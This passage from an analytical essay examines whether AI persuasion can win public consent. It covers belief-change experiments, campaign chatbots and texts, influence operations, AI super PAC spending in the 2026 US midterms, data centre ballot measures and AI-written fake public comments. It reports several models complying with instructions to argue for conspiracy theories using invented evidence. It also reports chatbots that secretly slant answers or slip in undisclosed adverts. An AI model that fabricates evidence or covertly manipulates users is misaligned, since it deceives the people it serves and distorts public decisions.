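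Costello and colleagues also instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still talked people out of a conspiracy theory about as well as before, but when it argued for one, belief rose by only 4.6 points, roughly two-thirds less than without the instruction. In about 15% of those conversations, it never made the case for the theory, and often argued against it after setting out the facts.

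In the rest it kept to mostly true statements and still had 64% of the ordinary model's effect. It could stress suggestive facts and leave out the context, much as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor could win extra convictions without telling a lie. (Whether this kind of persuasion counts as manipulation is a question about consent, which comes later.)

The accuracy rule worked well because few true facts support most conspiracy theories. It would probably do much less to restrain an operator that wanted approval for a data centre. The operator could fill a long conversation with true statements about jobs and tax revenue and never mention the water the centre would use. The operator also writes the AI's instructions, so an accuracy rule would constrain the operator only if someone else imposed it.

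In the last experiment, Costello and colleagues told four newer models to argue for a theory and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied in most conversations and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. This shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists such instructions, though the other three developers had not.

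### Election candidates and phone calls

*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments that Rand and others published in *Nature* in December 2025. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The larger shift was about four times the effect measured in tests of traditional political ads from the 2016 and 2020 campaigns.

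The team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada, with 1,530 people, and Poland, with 2,118. The chatbots moved opposition voters in those countries by about 10 points. The most likely reason for the difference from the US is that most Americans had made up their minds about Trump years earlier, although the experiments didn't test this. Science News reported that the shift in the US made people feel a little warmer towards a candidate they opposed, but was seldom enough to change how they planned to vote.

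The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the study. Chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though all the chatbots had instructions to rely on facts.

Conversations by voice could turn out differently, because an AI caller has to speak at a normal pace and can't deliver 294 words in under a second. That takes away much of the advantage AI had over the debaters. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*, describes an experiment in which AI callers phoned about 4,300 American adults in May and June 2025 and argued about government spending on either defence or aid to the poor. The political scientist Ethan Busby led the work, which appeared in *PNAS*.

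According to the Russian newspaper Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), the calls lasted two or three minutes, used GPT-4o with 14 synthetic voices, and on average moved people towards the AI's side. People changed their minds more about defence than about aid. Busby and his colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a male voice persuades better than a female one, and overall it didn't. Their summary, *The Sound of Persuasion*, adds that female voices did worse when they took positions at odds with gender stereotypes. The experiment shows that AI can persuade people over the phone, but no human callers took part, so we don't know whether AI would still beat a good canvasser there.

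### From opinions to signatures and donations

An operator that changes people's opinions still needs them to act on those opinions, because consent consists of things people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, the 14,779 participants, all adults in the UK, had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation with an AI persuader raised the proportion who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

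Facts did not explain these results. The instruction to supply information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at producing signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. An instruction that let the model mix all the methods raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. More generally, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures.

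The two effects also came from different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. A company could therefore gather many more signatures for its data centre without winning over a single opponent, just by having an AI system talk to residents who liked the idea anyway. Every signature would be real. But a council that took the longer list as a sign of growing support would be wrong, and it would have no fake names to find. (The project's opponents could do the same thing, if they could afford to reach their own supporters.)

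People don't always act on a change of mind, though. Costello and colleagues asked some of their participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory and say how likely they would be to publish it. When the AI had argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour dropped by about 24 percentage points. When the AI was told to argue for it, the share rose by less than 9 points with Claude, Gemini and Grok, and none of those increases was clearly more than chance. With GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, the share fell by about 21 points. Participants seem to have been more careful about what they would publish than about what they privately believed.

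The last test against human experts measured charity donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After talking with a canvasser or an AI system, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence. In this test the AI was told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, so information may well help when it bears directly on the action. However, giving away part of an unexpected £1 is very different from changing jobs or switching to a rival's product.

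### How long it lasts and who will listen

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments again, using the same questions, five to ten months after their conversations. AI had originally shifted these people's opinions by 12.9 points, and 1.9 points of that shift remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Listeners who got a new £1 bonus four and a half months after the fundraising conversations gave no more than the control group. The decline probably takes months, since 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect in the 2025 experiments remained after one month.

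How much an operator gains from persuasion depends on when it needs consent. A council votes once on a permit, so a company that talked to residents in the two weeks before the vote would get nearly the full effect. It would keep the permit even after residents had returned to their earlier views. But customers can cancel in any month, so a company relying on persuasion alone would have to keep persuading them. Its position would be closer to that of Hume's crown, which could not win the people over for every vote. Nobody has yet shown whether repeated conversations strengthen the effect or stop working.

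A short warning weakens the effect. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that people can instruct chatbots to persuade, and that chatbots may then present information selectively. The warning cut the change in people's views by about half. Also telling them which side the AI would take made no measurable difference. One of the two experiments was about denser housing in the participants' own neighbourhoods, the closest any of this research comes to a dispute over a data centre. Warned participants still changed their views somewhat, as did the voters in the *Nature* experiments, who knew what the chatbot was trying to do.

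All of these effects depend on people listening for several minutes while an AI system gives them a great deal of information, and the participants were paid to take part. In the 2025 experiments, they could stop after two exchanges and keep their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. People seem willing to continue a conversation once it has started, but it is much less certain that they would start one.

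In the earlier data centre example, the company needed to win over six of the 55 opponents in every hundred residents. In the contest with human experts, 48% of the people who opposed a policy before talking with AI supported it afterwards. Even if a company could match that, it would need twelve or thirteen opponents in every hundred residents to talk with its chatbot for a quarter of an hour shortly before the vote. In a town of 20,000 adults, that is about 2,500 people who dislike the project but are willing to hear the case for it. The AI could talk to all of them in an afternoon, but the company would have to find them first. The company could not easily avoid this problem by slipping its arguments into conversations about other things. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) found that a chatbot that did this for eight weeks barely changed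 its users' political views.

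## Does AI persuasion work in ordinary life and in election campaigns?

Most experiments on AI persuasion put people into a conversation about politics. To study ordinary use, Kalla and his co-authors gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. They registered their plan in advance, which stopped them from picking the most striking analysis afterwards.

The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against the user's existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

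Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely views are spread), while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. Someone in the middle of the range of opinion would end up ahead of about 51% of people after the secret persuasion and about 64% after the open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the secret persuasion shifted answers by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. If the three groups were of similar size, the 0.034 difference could be due to chance.

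Kalla and his co-authors conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a real chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. Users may go a long time without mentioning the subject, and they can close the chat if the chatbot keeps raising it.

It is less clear why the secret persuasion had so little effect. The chatbot may have had few chances to argue, or its arguments may have worked poorly when it had to slip them in. The difference matters to an operator because the chatbot would get more chances if people discussed politics with their assistants more often. The comparison also probably overstates the advantage of the open conversation, which came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade than the effect of anything the secret chatbot wrote in the first week.

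### Who replies to a campaign text

Election campaigns can't make voters talk either. In the 2026 US midterms, some tried to start conversations by text message. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, reports that a person almost always writes the opening text and the AI takes over if the voter replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes one reluctant customer, Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia. He had drafted a proposal to block data centres that lacked local support, but decided to use the chatbots as one more way to make voters feel his campaign was listening.

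Marty Santalucia, whose firm Vector Political sells the service, told Javaid that 5% to 10% of people reply and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. On those figures, 0.5% to 2% of the people contacted have a long conversation. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* gives totals for another firm, Convos, which texted voters in a Wisconsin Supreme Court race for a Democratic-aligned group. Tadepalli cites a campaign that got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Politics seems to put people off even outside a campaign. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in the journal *Science*, mentions a case where only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI.

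| Source of the figure | People or texts | Conversations or replies | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vector Political, in Javaid | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| Convos in Wisconsin, in KSL | Over 1 million voters | Over 10,000 | About 1% |
| One campaign, in Tadepalli | Not stated | Not stated | 1.7% |
| Invitation to discuss politics with an AI, in Huxiu | 8,000 people | 73 | 0.9% |

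(Vector Political's share is lower than its reply rate partly because one person may receive several texts, and the firm may not count a one-word answer as a conversation.)

At these rates, the company that wants a data centre in a town of 20,000 adults would win over too few people. It has 11,000 opponents and needs about 1,200 of them to change sides. If it texts them all and 1.7% reply, it talks with 187. Even if they all stay for 15 minutes and 48% change their minds, as in the contest with human experts, the company wins over about 90. At a reply rate of 10%, it would win over about 530, still less than half of what it needs. But a similar number to the 90 would be enough in a town where only 50.3% of adults opposed the project, because the company would need only about 60.

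In Wisconsin, if all 10,000 conversations had been with people on the other side, and each had worked as well as Kalla's open conversation, about 2,100 people would have changed their minds, or 0.2% of those the group had texted. That is a generous estimate, since people are usually harder to persuade about a candidate than about a policy. Chris Taylor, the judge Convos supported, won by a large margin that so few conversations could hardly explain.

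Ordinary text messages that don't use AI can have about as large an effect. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds* describes research on the 2018 midterms in which texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points. That would be 2,500 extra voters per million people texted, and recipients would not have to reply.

Campaigns also have a reason not to disclose that their chatbots are meant to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, compared the usual "AI-generated" label with a notice of the chatbot's purpose. Disclosing the intent to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive, which agrees with Orchinik and Rand's result for a short warning. The laws that Javaid describes in California and North Dakota require less disclosure. A campaign there has to tell voters in its first message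 that they are talking to a virtual assistant, but someone could read that and still expect neutral information.

### AI-made adverts and the midterm results

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts for the midterms, according to Tadepalli, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it. Republicans lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had been changing minds, voters would have swung late towards Republicans, who would have done better than their polls.

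The election result is weak evidence for this. Any advert that worked before the final polls would already have raised the Republicans' numbers in those polls, so his test can only detect persuasion in the last few days. A four-point error could also come from pollsters misjudging who would turn out. Republicans might have lost by more without the adverts, and there was no comparable electorate that didn't see them to check this against.

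The adverts couldn't ask voters what they thought or answer their objections, as the AI that proved so persuasive in experiments could. KSL describes one from the Texas Senate race, in which Ken Paxton's campaign used AI to show his Republican rival John Cornyn dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. Voters watched it as they would any other advert. Even if $187 million of such videos failed, that is little evidence of what a chatbot could do with a willing listener.

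Much of what AI did for campaigns was make their work cheaper. In *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026), Higher Ground Labs, which invests in technology for Democratic campaigns, mentions a survey in which 87% of campaigners and strategists used AI every day, largely behind the scenes. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republican strategists who used it to simulate how voters would react to events such as the Iran war. One Republican operative also expected AI agents to phone voters and argue for the party's candidates, which would test persuasion better than anything on television.

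### Foreign influence operations

Foreign governments have tried to reach voters through fake accounts, but the audience has mostly been other fake accounts. In OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used ChatGPT, which Tadepalli cites, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

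Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) traces a wave of posts on X in October, during the midterm campaign, to Doppelgänger, an operation backed by the Russian state. More than 50 fake personas posted about Israel, American politics and other subjects, and over 1,000 other accounts quoted those posts an estimated 150,000 times in three days. By 10 October, X had suspended many of the accounts, leaving about 38,000 of the quotes visible. No single post drew much interest from real users.

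Graphika's *The #Americans* reports a similar pattern for Spamouflage, a network of pro-China accounts, some of which posed as American voters. Most of the engagement came from inside the network. One exception was an account with 13,700 followers that real users regularly responded to. The operators had also somehow obtained an account about Philippine culture with more than 200,000 followers, perhaps because finding readers was harder than producing posts.

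These failures offer limited reassurance. Investigators are more likely to catch clumsy operations such as Doppelgänger, whose fake accounts posted in bursts timed to the second. A few hundred accounts that worked slowly, like those Schroeder and colleagues describe, might never appear in a report. Both networks also relied on short posts and other accounts' audiences, so their failures don't show whether an AI could win people over in long conversations.

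Alethea is more worried that AI chatbots, especially Grok, might cite Doppelgänger's false articles in answers about the election. The operation had copied the websites of real newspapers and filled the copies with these articles, which Google then indexed. Voters who scrolled past all 150,000 posts could still get the false claims from a chatbot they trusted.

### Is attention the missing ingredient?

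Tadepalli thinks one difference explains all these disappointing results: people who take part in an experiment have already agreed to listen, whereas a real canvasser must first get voters to listen. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise says it is harder to get people's attention than to persuade them. Even Rand, who helped run several of the experiments that found large effects, thinks it is hard to get people to engage with a bot, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

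Both the reply rates and the costs fit this argument. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. If skilled argument had been the main expense, AI should have cut the total by much more.

A saving of this size could still change an operator's decision. In the earlier bargaining example, the company stood to gain 17.5 from a campaign that cost 25, so it did better to bargain with the town. A similar saving would cut the cost to between 12 and 19. The company would run the campaign at 12 but still bargain at 19.

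Kalla's experiment is a problem for the simplest version of the argument, though. Participants had access to a chatbot for eight weeks, and the ones who got the secret arguments barely changed their views. Having people's attention every day isn't enough if they use the chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets. An operator needs them to think about the subject on which it wants their consent.

Persuasion does not always need a reply, either. Simon reports that conversations in the 2025 experiments with 19 models were 41% to 52% more effective than a single written message, so a written message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. A campaign could put its whole case into the opening text and not depend on replies. But the people in those experiments were paid to read, and Tom Carroll, who runs Convos, told Javaid that the era of the long political text is over.

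### When voters ask the AI

The attention problem largely disappears when the voter starts the conversation. Between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for information about elections, depending on how pollsters word the question, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) from CITP, a research centre at Princeton University. Higher Ground Labs describes a Californian whose ballot listed 61 candidates for governor. He uploaded it to Claude and called the result the most informed voting he had ever done.

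A voter like this has raised the subject himself and wants an answer, so his situation is closer to Kalla's open conversation than to the secret one. We can therefore learn little about him from Kalla's result for secret persuasion. If his assistant had a slant, he would encounter it while he was deciding.

CITP looked for such a slant in the last four days before the midterms. Its researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races and put the same questions to ChatGPT four times through each user's own account. ChatGPT could draw on its memory of the user's earlier conversations in only two of the four runs. Two AI judges then rated how far each answer favoured either party, without being told which runs the answers came from.

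With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the sources and tone hardly changed. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, which is hard for a user to notice without seeing the alternative.

This slant is small and would tend to keep people on the side they already favour, so it doesn't help any particular operator. CITP also measured only the answers, not what people did after reading them. But an operator could slant its assistant in one direction for everyone. KSL mentions a 2025 paper in which models with a partisan bias significantly changed voters' opinions, whether or not the voters already shared the bias. This fits Kalla's result best if a slant matters mainly when people are already discussing the subject.

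It isn't hard to build an assistant that serves someone other than its user. Inside Retail's *Has a chatbot slipped an ad into its response* describes an experiment with 179 people in which the researchers' chatbot worked undisclosed adverts into its help with everyday tasks. Hiding a political slant from outsiders may be harder. CITP detected a difference of about 0.1 on a seven-point scale using only 160 accounts, but it did so by comparing ChatGPT's answers with memory on and off. That comparison would miss a slant that a company had built into the model, because the answers would lean the same way in both cases.

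Even an effect as small as Kalla's could decide a close vote if the assistant were popular enough. If 30% of voters used the same assistant and it moved 1 in 100 of them from one side to the other, 0.3% of the electorate would switch, changing the gap between the two sides by 0.6 points. Few elections are that close. Kalla tested only one economic policy and one chatbot, and people may be easier to move on a local project they had never heard of before asking about it.

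An operator that doesn't own an assistant can try to influence what the assistant finds. Campaign staff at the Higher Ground Labs event had collected hundreds of chatbot answers about the California governor's race. When the chatbots searched the web, they relied heavily on local non-profit news sites. They also constantly cited the state's official page of candidate statements, although only one of the four candidates the staff tracked had submitted one. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study in which chatbots gave a more coherent account of the Republicans' economic case than of the Democrats'. The study suggests models are more likely to repeat a message coherently when a party frames it the same way everywhere.

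A company promoting a data centre could use the same method. In a town without a local newspaper, the company's own pages about jobs and tax revenue might be most of what an assistant found. A resident who asked whether to support the data centre would then get the company's case in the assistant's words, without the company having to contact her.

AI agents add another step by deciding which pages to open before the user sees anything. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) sets out a way to check how they choose. The researchers give an agent one remembered fact about the user, such as that he distrusts the mainstream media, and have it search the web to answer an election question. They can then compare its answer with that of an agent whose only note is that the user keeps a houseplant on his desk. A user sees only his own agent's answer, so if it leaves out residents' objections to a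 project, he may never learn that there was anything to refuse.

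## Did the AI industry's money win public approval in 2026?

In the 2026 US midterms, AI companies and their investors sought consent in a more familiar way than through chatbots. They paid for campaigns to elect politicians who might write the laws they wanted, using super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026).

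### Who paid, and for what

Two rival networks spent most of this money. The larger, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard for AI. Citation Needed's tracker describes the network's main aim as a federal framework that would override stronger state rules on matters such as consumer protection and liability. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) lists its main donors as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who together gave another $25 million. By April the network and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

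The other network, Public First, also receives AI money but wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic has also given millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that the nonprofit doesn't spend the money on elections. So a victory for "AI money" could be a victory for people who want more regulation.

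Much of the advertising made no case for AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that AI super PACs in Texas were running ads that didn't mention the technology. Such ads can help elect a friendly lawmaker without making voters like AI more. The elections are therefore a better test of whether operators could buy favourable laws than of whether they could have persuaded the public.

### The fight over Alex Bores

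By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI regulation. Bores ran for the Democratic nomination for the House seat in New York's 12th District and lost. Sataua reports that Public First spent about $15 million to help him and Leading the Future spent just over $8.1 million to stop him, which adds up to slightly more than Sledge's figure.

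Neither network got much for its money. Bores lost despite Public First's support, with almost twice as much AI money behind him as against him. But Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had kept one supporter of AI safety out of Congress and helped to send another. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Bores told The Intercept the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue.

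Defeating Bores may have mattered less to Leading the Future than frightening other legislators. According to Sledge, such groups copied their model from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake built up a huge fund, then used it to punish candidates who favoured regulation and reward allies in both parties. If an assembly member in another state saw what happened to Bores and quietly dropped a bill, the industry would have gained from its $8.1 million in a way that election results don't show.

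### The general election

The networks became much more cautious after the primaries. By 26 October Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races, although it had $34 million in hand. Sledge calculated that 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

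The results below come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | What AI groups spent | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), from pro-industry groups | Annie Andrews (Democrat) |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican), from Leading the Future | Sam Forstag (Democrat) |
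| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her later, from a group that wants regulation | Don Davis (Democrat) |
| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), from Leading the Future; $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican), from Public First | Jared Moskowitz |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican), from Public First | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) |
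| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary, from Public First | Shomari Figures (Democrat) |
| Nebraska Senate | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican), from Public First | Pete Ricketts, over an independent |

A candidate's party predicted the result much better than the source of their AI money did. Democrats won all six of these races in which they faced a Republican, whichever network had helped them. In Florida, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First, even though Public First spent three times as much. Public First nevertheless called the election a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

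The 2026 elections swung heavily to the Democrats. They gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), and two days after the election Republicans had made no net gain in any chamber. Democrats also won control of Congress, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). A super PAC that backed Republicans in close races was likely to lose that year, whatever it wanted from them.

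The same swing weakens the evidence in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), which found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records of favouring AI. That count is meaningful only if Republicans who kept their seats were less favourable, and Republicans in Congress leaned towards data centres overall, averaging 3.64 on Newsweek's scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster).

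South Carolina's result is harder to explain by party alone, because Graham ran about ten points behind the Republican candidate for governor (Gioino, 2026, *In Democrats’ second Senate flip of the night*). The industry put more money behind her than behind any other candidate in a competitive general-election race, and Andrews made that support an argument against her. Andrews called her "Data Center Darline" and built a website with that name. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) describes an ad from a pro-Andrews group claiming that data centres were paying for Graham's campaign to escape regulation.

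Graham had other weaknesses, though. She had been in the Senate only since July, when she took the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, and opponents attacked her as the choice of Washington insiders. CBS News' *GOP super PAC pours $5 million* reports that a Republican super PAC put $5 million into the race, so AI groups were not her only large backers. The ten-point gap shows that voters had doubts about Graham herself, but not how many of those doubts concerned data centres.

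### The industry's case

Some of the figures critics quote are also weak evidence about AI. White counted nine losses for crypto and AI super PACs in the first twelve competitive races with a clear result. The super PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side, but $64 million of that was crypto money in one race, the Ohio Senate election.

The clearest claim of success also came from crypto. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that a Fairshake spokesman claimed 86 winners in 93 races. By White's count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future's record needs the same scrutiny, because the group spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

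Backing candidates who are sure to win could still be a sensible use of money. White herself thinks such spending buys or rewards loyalty. A member of Congress who didn't need $200,000 to win may still feel grateful for it, or nervous about who will get it next time. If so, the money would gain influence over officials without the public's approval, and the effect would appear in votes on overriding state AI laws rather than in election results.

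### What voters thought about AI, and how much it mattered

Polls from the campaign suggest that the industry had not won that approval. Seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own area in a Gallup survey in May, and a CNN poll in September, which Rouhandeh cites, found that more than 75% had fears or concerns about the growth of AI. In Ohio, 71% of people favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. (Opinion might have been worse still without the industry's spending, which these polls didn't set out to measure.)

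However, few people voted mainly on AI. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, in which only 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest share of any option. If they had all switched from the Republican to the Democrat, the gap between the parties would have changed by two points, less than half of Andrews's 4.4-point lead in South Carolina. The 1% figure may be a little low, because voters who blamed data centres for higher electricity bills might have chosen the cost of living instead.

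The same poll asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, and respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. These answers are consistent, because a voter can dislike data centres, want Congress to restrain them, and still choose a senator for other reasons. Her one vote in a general election has to cover everything from healthcare to the Iran war, so a data centre operator can withstand her disapproval as long as she cares more about something else.

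Politicians may back away from an unpopular cause even when few votes depend on it. Jon Husted had welcomed data centres as Ohio's lieutenant governor, but as a senator he sponsored a bill to stop households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need. His opponent, Sherrod Brown, still called him "the face of data centers", and won. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser whom Mills quotes, noticed that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who are from different parties, both became more sceptical of data centres as election day approached. A candidate in a close race has little to gain by defending an industry that most people distrust. This gives the public some leverage over lawmakers, although it is weaker and less predictable than a direct vote on the issue.

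### Voting on the data centre itself

On 3 November, voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and the side that wanted to limit development won 40 of them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of certain developments. Bonatesta's account for Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, describes the effects of those 40 results.

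| What voters did | Measures | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved a full ban | 5 | Nobody can build a data centre there |
| Approved a partial ban | 12 | Large data centres, or all but narrow exceptions, are banned |
| Approved a moratorium | 3 | Development stops for six months |
| Approved zoning rules | 2 | Developers need land zoned for that use |
| Required voter approval | 2 | Projects above a set size or cost need a public vote |
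| Required financial guarantees | 1 | Developers who want certain tax breaks must give the community guarantees |
| Refused to open land to data centres | 5 | The existing limits on the land remain |
| Rejected a set of negotiating terms | 1 | The village loses its guide for talks with a developer |
| Gave advice | 9 | None in law |

Most of these votes had legal force, but only within one town or county. All seven measures in Illinois were advisory, although the state has more than 200 working data centres. Four of the partial bans, in the Ohio towns of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, apply only to data centres that use more than 25 megawatts.

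The swing to the Democrats explains the races for Congress much better than it explains these results. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted for restrictions. The 41 places aren't a fair sample of the country, since opponents often had to organise and gather signatures to get a vote. But Gallup's national figure suggests that many other towns would have voted the same way.

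Wilmington, Ohio, shows how much power a direct vote can give a small number of people. The council had rezoned four pieces of land for a proposed $6 billion data centre. Residents needed 1,122 valid signatures to force a referendum, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, and handed in 1,529. In November voters rejected all four rezonings. The developer needed that particular land and the voters could withhold it, whereas in New York Public First spent $15 million on one candidate who still lost the primary.

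Mamo says some parts of the country want the development, so developers can still look elsewhere, but each ban leaves them fewer places to build. In the earlier bargaining example, the company would still have 20 if the town stopped its project. If bans elsewhere cut that to 10, the town's share would rise from 38 to 42 (with r at 0.8), even though nothing in the town had changed.

Voter-approval rules may give residents more bargaining power than bans do, because a developer has no reason to offer anything to a town that can't approve its project. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would cover more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts or need more than half a million gallons of water a day. A company that wants to build there has to offer terms that most voters will accept, but it also has a strong reason to influence the vote by other means.

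Persuasion may not be the easiest of those means. Buchanan, who runs Cygnal, told focus groups that data centres support services such as GPS and Netflix, and some participants replied that those already worked fine. Keeping a question off the ballot removes the need to persuade voters. In Independence, Missouri, residents tried to force a vote on a data centre's tax incentives, but the city said its charter didn't allow a referendum on them, and in March a judge agreed. In Mason, Michigan, people who thought the city's new data centre rules were too weak gathered signatures to put them to a vote. The council repealed the rules, which cancelled the referendum, and the mayor pointed out that the council could pass them again at its next meeting.

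## Can AI fake public support, and does the fake drown out the real?

A company that can't persuade enough residents might still persuade officials that residents agree with it. People were faking public support on a huge scale before AI could write a convincing letter. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received about 22 million comments, and in 2021 the New York Attorney General's office reported that about 18 million of them were fake.

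Both sides sent fake comments. Broadband companies spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents a comment, on a campaign that submitted more than 8.5 million comments for repeal. The campaign hired marketing firms to collect real people's agreement, often in return for gift cards or prize draws, but most of the firms invented the agreement and used people's names without asking. A 19-year-old student in California sent 7.7 million comments against repeal with little more than a computer and software that made up names and addresses.

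Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford University, could still find the real comments by setting aside everything that repeated a template. That left about 800,000 comments, of which 99.7% opposed repeal. The FCC repealed the rule anyway, by three votes to two.

Singel's method relied on the fakes repeating each other, and a language model can make every comment different. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used GPT-2, an early and weak model, to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's public health insurance. They made up more than half of all the comments the government received on it. People who tried to tell them from genuine comments did no better than chance. (Weiss then told the officials what he had done and withdrew them.)

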